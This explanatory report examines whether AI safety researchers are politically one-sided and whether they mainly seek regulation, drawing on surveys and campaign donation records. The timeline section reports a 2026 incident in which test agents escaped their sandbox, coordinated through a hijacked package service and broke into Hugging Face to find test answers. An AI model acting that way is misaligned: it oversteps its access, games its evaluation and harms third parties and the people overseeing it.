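# The Politics of AI Safety Researchers and the Claim That Their Movement Mainly Seeks Regulation

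## Who the AI safety movement is and what it is accused of

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It began as a topic on web forums in the 2000s and is now a research field with its own donors, campaign groups and lobbyists. Many of its members fear that AI poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, they have pressed governments to act. Critics, most of them American, say the movement is politically one-sided and wants regulation more than safety.

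### The groups

Both friends and critics tend to speak of the movement as one body. It contains at least six groups, which overlap.

Technical safety researchers run experiments on AI models and work on theory. Much of their work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Policy researchers study which laws, standards or treaties might reduce the danger. The term "AI safety researcher" covers both groups. AI safety advocates campaign, lobby or donate for measures against such harm, whether or not they also do research.

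Two more groups work at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One is the safety staff, who study and test their employer's models. They worry about the company's business, but they also earn a salary from it and often own shares in it. The other is the executives, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who sell AI and also warn the public about it.

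The sixth group consists of two communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalists, from which many of the others come. EA is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good through evidence and argument. As Roytburg explains in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it, and some members later turned to "longtermism", the view that preventing existential risks should come before short-term causes. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a leading funder of AI safety work. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The rationalist community centers on the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, where many of the arguments about AI risk first took shape.

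What is true of one of these groups may not be true of another. The claim that people call for AI regulation because it helps their business is at least plausible for Anthropic, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. It is a poor fit for Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). Shapira grants that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but he attacks the company because he thinks its work makes building AI look acceptable for everybody. A law that entrenched Anthropic would therefore be a defeat for him.

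Opinions differ within the groups too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 safety experts how things might go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer, a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from ours, but more of them disputed it than the interviewer had expected. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the field has no single view.

### From web forums to the 2026 midterms

- 2005 to 2013: On the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, amateurs and academics worked out early arguments about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. EA took shape in Oxford in the same years.
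- 2014 to 2022: Money and institutions followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, OpenAI opened in 2015, and in 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This was the turn to public policy.
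- 30 May 2023: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported.
- September and October 2025: California enacted SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get such laws.
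- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, by the count that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal for tools to slow AI development if necessary.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, on dates that Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* gives as 4 and 8 September. The following weekend Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk broadly backed him and President Trump did not, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*.
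- November 2026: Democrats won the midterm elections and prepared a series of AI bills for January.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has come up in nearly every argument since. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off, on a set of exercises named ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, taking long series of steps on their own, inside a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, reached the internet through it, and used it as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach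 ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production "workers" and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and went public on 21 July. No human had directed the attack, and OpenAI's technical report described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training runs, and the news brought what Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) described as "fresh calls for curbs on the technology".

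### The charge that safety is a pretext

The best-known form of the accusation predates the incident. On 14 October 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who had just shared an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (quoted in Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025).

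The quarrel arose from SB 53, which California's governor had signed about two weeks before. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*; OpenAI said after its passage that it could "live with it". Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. A law with such thresholds would avoid much of the damage that Sacks complained of. But in his answer Clark did not address whether it would burden Anthropic's large rivals more than Anthropic.

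The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the commercial case at length. It grants that Amodei may well have some benevolent intentions, but argues that the rules he wants would keep newcomers out whatever his motives are, because only rich, established firms can easily afford approvals and outside evaluators. It adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

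Sacks has also made a political charge that does not depend on anyone's profits. In May 2025, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, he accepted that AI carries real risks but said that people were exaggerating them to serve "a very specific ideological and political agenda". The agenda was "global AI governance", by which he meant controls on computing power and international agreements. He tied it to the Biden administration, whose executive order and chip-export rules moved in that direction and some of whose staff had moved to Anthropic. His co-host David Friedberg explained that a great change leaves a vacuum, and that "fear is a great way of getting into power".

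By November 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and his prediction had become more pessimistic. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that he expected Democrats to set up a federal department that approves every frontier model and to end up with "a surveillance and censorship state". His prediction has some basis, since Michigan's Democratic senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency with the power to block releases and order shutdowns. But the same article reports that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, over a federal power to block unsafe models, so interest in such a power is not confined to Sacks's opponents.

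Critics also object to the movement's funding. Sacks has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", relying on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few EA donors. Roytburg quotes Open Philanthropy's reply that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Chamath Palihapitiya, another of Sacks's co-hosts, made a related charge against Anthropic, saying that its safety warnings tend to coincide with its fundraising. Evidence for one of these charges does little to support the others, since a donor's grant to a think tank, for example, does not show whether Anthropic wants to hurt start-ups.

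### The opposite charge

A second group of critics, on the left and in AI ethics, also distrust talk of extinction, but because they think it helps companies escape regulation.

An early statement of this view came three days after the press began covering the 2023 pause letter. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers who had warned about large language models two years earlier. They blamed the letter on "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of existing systems, which they listed as worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted the law to make developers document and disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products produce. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute,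 which studies the social effects of AI, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

Gebru later extended the argument with the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace the ambition to build human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics and hold that those promoting such AI use the language of safety "to evade accountability". They group EA and the rationalists with five related schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL, which they coined in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, makes a milder version of the argument. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to placing superintelligence above democratic governance and the environment.

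Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He argues that AI executives exaggerate a harm their product might do one day so that discrimination and deepfakes look small beside it, whereas tobacco companies cast doubt on harm their product was already doing. He notes that executives who called for the 2023 moratorium did not keep to it, and that the European Commission's president repeated the extinction warning that September and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence does not show that the warning caused the later push. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw that a story worked and kept telling it than that they had a secret plan.

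Sacks and Kayser-Bril can both be right if they are describing different rules. A company might welcome a licensing scheme that burdens newcomers and dread a liability law for the products it already sells. But the two claims can hardly both be true of the same rule, since an executive cannot be using fear both to obtain it and to avoid it. The way to test the claims is to look at which rules each actor supports.

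### Three explanations and what would tell them apart

These disputes involve three explanations for the movement's goals. The first is regulatory ambition, which means that people want regulation for the power, advantage or social control it brings and give safety as the stated reason. The second is sincere concern, which means that people ask for rules because they believe a catastrophe is possible and think rules would help. The third is funding incentives, which means that people warn of catastrophe because donors or investors pay for warnings. This can happen without anyone lying, through a selection effect. A donor hires people who already agree, the others find different work, and the field comes to express the donor's views even though nobody has changed their mind.

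Each leads one to expect something different.

| | Timing | Rules favoured | Behaviour that costs the actor something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory ambition | Demands rise when a political opening appears, whatever the evidence of danger | Wide discretion for officials, or fixed costs that rivals feel more | Rare, unless the rule repays the cost |
| Sincere concern | Warnings start before they bring money or influence, and rise with AI capabilities and incidents | Limits on the most capable systems only; also remedies other than law, such as technical research | Resignations, lost pay or shares, support for rules that hurt one's own employer |
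| Funding incentives | Themes change after grants or investment do | Whatever the funder prefers, with little variety among its grantees | Rare where it would offend the funder; activity fades when the money stops |

The last column covers costly signals, acts that require a large sacrifice from someone who does not hold the belief they express. Sacks himself proposed such a test when Amodei and Altman spoke of slowing down in September 2026. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, which told them to go ahead without waiting for Washington: "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

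The challenge is fair, but slowing down would be stronger evidence of sincerity than carrying on would be of cynicism. If a company slowed down alone and lost customers as a result, ambition would be a poor explanation. A company that carries on may be cynical, or it may believe that a less careful rival would overtake it, in which case a sincere executive would also ask for a law that binds everyone. In the same post, however, Sacks gave selfish reasons for slowing down, namely liability for cyberattacks and customers who prefer reliable models, which make it less clear evidence of sincerity.

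The explanations can all be partly true, even of one person. A researcher may lie awake over extinction, live on a grant from a donor with the same fear, and enjoy being consulted by senators. So an observation counts only to the extent that it is likelier under one explanation than under another. In symbols, for sincerity $S$, ambition $A$ and evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid A)}$$

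The burst of demands for regulation after the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about motives. Frightened people would make such demands, and so would people who had waited for an opening, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A resignation can be much stronger evidence. To use invented numbers, if one in 50 sincere employees would give up a lucrative job in protest, but only one in 1,000 insincere employees would, then a resignation multiplies the odds of sincerity by 20. Staying is negligible evidence of bad faith, because nearly all employees would stay whether or not they were sincere.

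## What surveys show about political identity

It is easier to test whether the movement is politically one-sided than to test claims about its motives, because pollsters can ask people how they identify politically. Only one known survey of alignment researchers included this question, and the rest of the evidence comes from two neighboring communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists. Conservatives are very rare among respondents from all three groups. It is much less certain how far left the other respondents are, or whether "left" is the right word for them.

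### The survey of alignment researchers

In the spring of 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran two online surveys, one for technical alignment researchers and one for EAs who did not work on alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reported about 125 responses to the first and 250 to the second. About 55% of the alignment researchers and about 80% of the EAs called themselves progressive to some extent. Four alignment researchers and two EAs called themselves conservative.

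Roughly two in five alignment researchers chose neither label. Berg mentions a variety of other views among them, including many written-in affiliations that AE Studio grouped under "Other". Some of these people are probably libertarians, since libertarians are common on LessWrong and the alignment researchers scored higher than the EAs on liberty as a moral value.

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting a form on LessWrong and the EA Forum. For each eligible respondent, it donated $40 to an organization the respondent chose. To be eligible, an alignment researcher needed a current grant, and an EA had to spend more than five hours a week on some cause. The researchers who named their employer came from 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research and METR. Google DeepMind is not on the list, though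 its staff may have answered without naming it. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and 18% led or helped lead an organization.

Readers soon disputed who the respondents were. One reader, who had started the survey but not finished it, guessed that it had mainly reached junior people with spare time, many of them not fully employed in the field, and that the "leaders" ran small or informal groups. AE Studio responded with the list of employers and said that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also argued that $40 for 15 minutes, or $160 an hour, should attract even busy people who already give to charity.

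The list of employers is good evidence that the respondents were researchers. It is weaker evidence that they were typical researchers, because it shows only that at least one person from each organization replied, and a single OpenAI employee is not a representative sample of OpenAI's staff.

Another respondent had filled in the form after seeing it promoted in the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a training program that was short of money at the time. This person wrote that the $40 was a strong motive and that they doubted they had done enough alignment research to count. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations from the alignment survey. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had reported involvement with the camp. That is compatible with the complaint, because people may give to a program without belonging to it.

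The same respondent analyzed the public data and found that personality scores hardly depended on whether someone had published a paper, but political answers did. For example, about 55% of published researchers supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of the others. This doesn't establish that published researchers are also less progressive. But if seniority is correlated with one political opinion, it may be correlated with others, in which case the headline figure depends on the mix of beginners and veterans in the sample.

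### Chance and sampling bias

Suppose for a moment that the 125 were a random draw from the whole field. The usual 95% interval for the progressive share is then

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{125}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.09,$$

or about 46% to 64%. So even with perfect sampling, these data could not establish that most alignment researchers are progressive.

For the four conservatives, who make up 3.2% of the sample, this formula works badly. It gives a range from 0.1% to 6.3%, and its lower end is implausibly close to zero for a group that demonstrably exists. Wilson's interval behaves better for small counts. With $\hat p = 0.032$, $n = 125$ and $z = 1.96$ it is

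$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.046 \pm 0.033,$$

which runs from about 1% to 8%.

But the sample was not a random draw. It consists of people who read two particular forums, saw a post and chose to respond. If conservatives were less likely than others to do all that, the survey understates their number, and neither formula takes any account of it. Let $s$ be the share of conservatives among the respondents and let $k$ be how likely a conservative researcher was to respond, relative to any other researcher. The true share $\pi$ is then

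$$\pi=\frac{s}{s+k(1-s)}.$$

The response rates in these examples are invented. If conservatives were half as likely to respond as everyone else ($k=1/2$), their true share would be 6%. If they were a third as likely, it would be 9%, which is outside the interval. The progressive figure is just as sensitive to response rates. If progressives were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 38%, a minority of the field. Collecting 12,500 responses from the same forums would shrink the margin on the 55% to less than one percentage point but would not reduce the bias.

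Nobody knows the real response rates, because nobody has a list of all alignment researchers to compare the sample with. The people who responded may differ from those who didn't. A conservative in a mostly progressive field may prefer not to discuss politics, even on an anonymous form. A senior researcher at a frontier developer may have little time for forums, whatever their politics.

The formula can also estimate how much response bias it would take to hide a typical share of conservatives. About 23% of Americans aged 18 to 29 call themselves conservative. For alignment researchers to match that, conservatives among them would have to be about nine times less likely to respond than their colleagues, which is hard to believe. Conservatives are therefore scarce in the field even after any reasonable correction, but the claim that most researchers are progressive may not hold.

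The gap between EAs and alignment researchers is more reliable than either group's percentage alone. AE Studio recruited both groups in the same way and asked them the same question, so much of the bias in one sample should also be in the other. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. Critics who treat AI safety as a branch of EA should therefore expect its technical researchers to be noticeably less progressive than EAs in general.

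### Effective altruists

The research group Rethink Priorities runs a much larger survey of EAs, the EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents in its 2024 edition. It found that 70% were on the left or center-left, 11.9% in the center, 7.3% libertarian and 4.5% on the right or center-right.

The survey has covered politics since 2014, except in 2020. Over that decade the center-left share rose steadily. The libertarian share fell in the early years and has since stayed about level. Between 2022 and 2024 the share who chose "left" dropped, while the combined right and center-right share rose from about 3% to 4.5%.

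The number of respondents also fell by about 40% between those two editions, which led one reader to suggest that leftists had quit the movement because of its scandals rather than become more moderate. David Moss of Rethink Priorities tested this by matching people who had identified themselves in both years through a login or an email address. If leftists had quit at a higher rate, a larger share of them than of other groups should have been missing in 2024. Moss could not find 77% of the 2022 leftists in the later data, compared with 73% of the center-left and 74% of the centrists, a slight difference.

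Of the 228 leftists he did find, 61 had moved to the center-left. Only 7 of 292 people had made the opposite move. Careless answers would produce moves in both directions, so most of this looks like a real change in how people describe themselves. Part of it may be a return to normal, because the share of leftists in 2022 was above the earlier trend. The matched group also includes only people who stayed interested enough to answer twice.

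People on the right went missing somewhat more often. Moss could not find 67 of the 79 people who had been right or center-right in 2022. At the other groups' rate, the number would have been about 59, a difference of eight people, and he called this weak evidence. If the difference is real, it is a selection effect that helps keep the community left of center.

The EA Survey also gives a reason to distrust AE Studio's sample of EAs. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the EA Survey team objected that its own data, from many more people, showed a different ranking of causes. AE Studio replied that it had surveyed only actively involved EAs and had worded its questions differently. The EA Survey team then looked at its own most involved respondents, including more than 500 employees of EA organizations, and their results still differed from AE Studio's.

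The two surveys also differ on politics by more than their margins of error allow, though both are supposed to describe EAs in 2024. Two conservatives in 250 gives a Wilson interval of about 0.2% to 3%, which is below the 4.5% in the EA Survey. The samples differ, and so does the wording, since a person may accept "center-right" but reject "conservative".

### Rationalists

LessWrong has surveyed its users since 2009, with some gaps. These surveys are the main evidence for the view that rationalists are libertarians rather than progressives.

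*2022 Survey Results*, by the organizer who writes as Screwtape, reports that libertarian was the most common answer to the question about politics. Of the 165 people who answered, 56 (33.9%) chose libertarian, 45 (27.3%) liberal and 27 (16.4%) social democratic. Three chose conservative and three reactionary. In the 2023 census, liberal was the most common answer. Of the 493 people who answered, 32.3% chose liberal, 25.2% libertarian and 22.3% social democratic.

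Screwtape blamed the 2022 result on a mistake in the form, which let people write in their own label under "Other" and might have drawn votes away from the liberals. That explanation has only modest support, because just ten people used the option, and if all ten had chosen liberal instead, the libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55. Chance is a simpler explanation, since a lead of 11 is about what random variation produces when two groups have 101 members between them. The 2022 census is therefore poor evidence that libertarians were ever the largest group on LessWrong, though a quarter to a third of users is an unusually high share.

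In the 2024 census, which had 279 respondents, liberals again led with 36.4%, followed by libertarians with 27.5% and social democrats with 17.8%. Conservatives made up 5.0%, up from 2.0% a year earlier. This is the latest edition with published results. According to *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the next census would stay open until January 2026 and an analysis was due late that month, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of such posts, lists only the questionnaire for that edition.

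These are surveys of readers, most of whom don't work in AI. In 2024 only 15.4% worked or studied in the field. Where the organizer advertises also affects how many people respond and who they are. In 2023 Screwtape promoted the census in one place after another to see what worked, and one in six respondents arrived through the chat service Discord.

The survey run by the blog Astral Codex Ten gets far more responses, because every subscriber receives it by email. *ACX Survey Results 2024* counts 5,981 respondents, nearly 70% of whom placed themselves on the left half of the political scale. Those who also identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the other respondents. They were less often conservative and more often liberal or libertarian.

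Among the blog's readers who identified as EAs, 16.4% placed themselves on the right half of the scale, more than three times the 4.5% in the EA Survey. Part of the gap comes from the blog's ten-point scale, which has no midpoint, so centrists had to pick a side. Of these EAs, 9.7% chose the point just right of center. Excluding them leaves 6.7% on the right, which is not far from the EA Survey's figure.

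Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 7.4% of 5,975 respondents had a favorable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% the year before. He had just won about half of the popular vote. With samples this large, the increase is very unlikely to be chance. The conservative share on LessWrong and the right-leaning share in the EA Survey also rose over roughly the same period. These numbers fit the impression of some rationalists that their community has shifted slightly to the right, although each group is still tiny.

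The 2025 survey also surprised the blog's author, Scott Alexander, whose posts about crime fill up with comments demanding harsher punishment. Yet 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for someone caught ten times. Anyone who judges the politics of these communities by their forum posts could easily misjudge them in the same way.

### Compared with other Americans

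In November 2025 Pew Research Center's *The 2026 Pew Research Political Typology* (2026) surveyed US adults and sorted them into nine groups by their political views. The four groups with "left" or "liberal" leanings in their names make up 48% of adults, the four on the right 44%, and a "Tuned-Out Middle" 9%. The table lists these figures beside those from the surveys above. For LessWrong, "left" combines liberals, social democrats, greens, socialists and communists, and "right" combines conservatives and reactionaries.

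| Source | Group | Answers | Left | Libertarian | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg | Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | 55% | under "Other" or not reported | 3% |
| Berg | EAs, 2024 | about 250 | 80% | under "Other" or not reported | 1% |
| EA Survey | EAs, 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 7% | 4.5% |
| *2022 Survey Results* | LessWrong users, 2022 | 165 | 52% | 34% | 4% |
| LessWrong census | LessWrong users, 2023 | 493 | 65% | 25% | 3% |
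| LessWrong census | LessWrong users, 2024 | 258 | 63% | 28% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 2025 | national sample | 48% | no such group | 44% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because each survey used different labels and many of the respondents are not American. But the gap between 3% or 6% and 44% is too large for different labels to explain.

All American adults may be the wrong comparison for a group of young graduates. Screwtape compared Astral Codex Ten readers with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and found the readers younger, more often male and less religious. The comparison is of little use on politics because one survey has a ten-point scale and the other a seven-point scale, and Screwtape called his own method of combining them statistically unsound. Differences in wording also affected the comparison on AI. Astral Codex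 Ten readers at first appeared less worried about AI than the general public, until Screwtape noticed that the General Social Survey had asked about losing jobs and the blog had asked about existential risk.

The EA Survey team has tried to estimate how much of the skew comes from age and education. In its 2022 data, 77% of American EAs leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1. The ratio of liberals to conservatives is about 34 to 23 among Americans aged 18 to 29, and 36 to 27 among those with postgraduate degrees, so age and education account for only a small part of the skew. Exposure may also contribute, since about twice as many Democrats as Republicans have heard of EA. The skew may also sustain itself, because people tend to join groups where they meet others like themselves, and so it could persist after its original cause is gone.

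Academics are another natural comparison. In a survey of 1,803 philosophers, 33% accepted or leaned toward egalitarianism, 16.3% toward communitarianism and 13.4% toward libertarianism, while the rest gave some other answer. The LessWrong survey uses a different question, but libertarians seem to be about twice as common on the forum as among philosophers. The forum does resemble academia in its lack of conservatives. Berg draws the same parallel and warns that this lack could cause the problems familiar from academia, particularly as policy advocacy becomes a larger part of the work.

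The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these surveys reports separately on policy researchers or lobbyists, the people who write the proposals that critics object to. AE Studio surveyed technical researchers. The EA Survey found that 12.8% of its most engaged respondents were pursuing government and policy work, but its published results do not give that group's politics.

People on the policy side of AI safety may well lean further left than the engineers, though nobody has measured this. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, looked at the interests of 719 applicants and found that AI governance skewed most toward women, while the study of the inner workings of models skewed most toward men. MATS suggested that this was because many of the women came from the humanities and many of the men from software, physics and mathematics. In the United States, women and humanities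 graduates tend to lean further left than male engineers.

### What "progressive" and "left" mean here

AE Studio counted 55% of alignment researchers as progressive, including anyone who called themselves progressive "to some extent". Pew applies the name "Leftward Progressives" to only 7% of American adults. The AE Studio figure therefore does not show that 55% of alignment researchers are activists of that kind.

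Nationality also makes the labels harder to interpret. Only about half of LessWrong's respondents live in the United States, and the EA Survey is international too. A Dutch respondent who votes for a centrist party may be to the left of most American Democrats on health care, and may tick "center" or "left" depending on which country they have in mind.

Questions about particular policies avoid some of these difficulties, and the 2022 LessWrong census asked several, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 on abortion, where 5 meant pro-choice, and 4.1 on immigration, where 5 meant open borders or close to it. The averages for taxes (2.7) and the minimum wage (2.8) leaned slightly toward lowering them. Support for a basic income averaged 3.7. Someone with these opinions is liberal on social questions and near the middle on economic ones, where they like giving people cash but are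 wary of setting prices by law, so "left" describes about half of their views.

Some EAs go further and call the leftward skew an artifact of the movement's many educated city professionals, for whom "left" is partly a sign of group membership. In their view, these professionals actually hold a technocratic liberalism shared by centrist Democrats in the United States, Britain's Liberal Democrats and the moderate Republicans of the Rockefeller era. Its typical policies are ones that economists like, such as carbon taxes instead of bans, free trade, cash welfare, and cheaper housing through looser zoning.

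People who describe themselves as above partisan politics can still vote almost entirely for one side. In the EA Survey, many respondents chose "left" even though "center-left" was an option. The Americans in the 2022 LessWrong census were heavily Democratic. *2022 Survey Results* gives the number of Republicans as 2 in one place and 7 in another, but either number is small compared with the 36 Democrats.

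The label "technocratic liberal" also does little to reassure the critics. David Sacks complained about global governance and controls on computing power, which a technocratic liberal is more likely to propose than a socialist is. Even sympathetic descriptions of EA politics portray its members as somewhat elitist and more comfortable in think tanks and the civil service than in mass campaigns. But they also describe a preference for small, reversible reforms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a movement eager for control.

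LessWrong users have little faith in the officials who would regulate AI. In the 2023 census, respondents gave the statement that the government knows well how to balance costs and benefits an average agreement of 2.0 out of 5, the lowest score among the statements about government and finance.

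## What campaign donations show

Unlike surveys, donation records cover everyone who gave more than a small sum to a federal campaign, including people who would never fill out a form on a web forum. Donations from AI company staff lean clearly toward Democrats, as the surveys would suggest. But much of the money went to candidates based on their positions on AI, and some of the largest donors gave to both parties.

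### How the records come about

American campaigns and political committees report their receipts to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them. A campaign must list the name, address, employer and occupation of anyone who gives it more than $200 in an election cycle, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*. The campaign lists whatever employer and occupation the donor reports. If the donor leaves them out, the campaign need only show that it made "best efforts" to get them, according to the FEC's *Best efforts to document receipts*.

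How much a person may give, and whether the public learns of it, depends on how the money is given. Hard money is money given directly to a candidate's campaign. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Most of the rules below come from Shultz's *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026), and the limit for company committees comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

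| Route | Limit for one person | Does the public learn the donor's name? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign (hard money) | $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election | Yes, above $200 |
| A company committee that collects from staff, such as Anthropic's AnthroPAC | $5,000 a year | Yes, above $200 |
| A super PAC | None | Yes, but the donor may be a nonprofit |
| A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code | None | No |

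The federal records leave out gifts to state and local candidates. For example, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) describes donations made while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. Many researchers cannot appear in the federal records because US law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from donating.

The entries also contain mistakes. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* mentions a donor whose $17,500 in gifts was listed under OpenAI, although the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. Donors can also be hard to identify by name. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, found a $25,000 gift to a Texas Republican group from a Thomas B. Brown who worked at Anthropic and called himself an "engineer". Shultz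 wrote only that the gift appeared to be the co-founder's, because he usually gives a more senior title.

### Donations by company staff

Transformer, a publication about AI whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, analyzed FEC data through March 2026. It found 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Anthropic employees gave the most to Alex Bores of New York ($186,000) and Scott Wiener of California (more than $110,000), both of whom had written state AI laws. Together, the two candidates received about a third of the money Anthropic employees gave.

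The average Anthropic donor gave more than $12,500, which implies only about 70 donors. The median was $6,500, and the three largest donors gave about a third of the total. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so these donors are at most a few percent of its staff.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, made a similar tally for April to June 2026 and also broke it down by party. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing* gives the results. The last column below leaves out money that went to neither party.

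| Staff of | Total | To Democrats | To Republicans | Democratic share of party money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1,616,000 | 68.8% | 12.9% | 84% |
| Google | over $608,000 | 72.4% | 1.8% | 98% |
| OpenAI | about $296,000 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Meta | $245,000 | over 65% | 22% | about 75% |
| xAI | $1,641 | 63% | 37% | 63% |

Critics accuse Anthropic of partisanship more often than any other company, but on this measure its staff were less one-sided than Google's or OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff gave Republicans about 19 times as much as Google's staff did. The news service could not tell whether the Google and Meta donors worked on AI.

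One gift can shift these percentages a lot. Anthropic researcher Daniel Ziegler's $500,000 gift to DreamNYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, made up 31% of the company's total for the quarter. Without it, the Democratic share of the staff's party money would fall from 84% to about 75%. OpenAI's figures are even more sensitive, since a $200,000 gift to the same super PAC made up two-thirds of its total.

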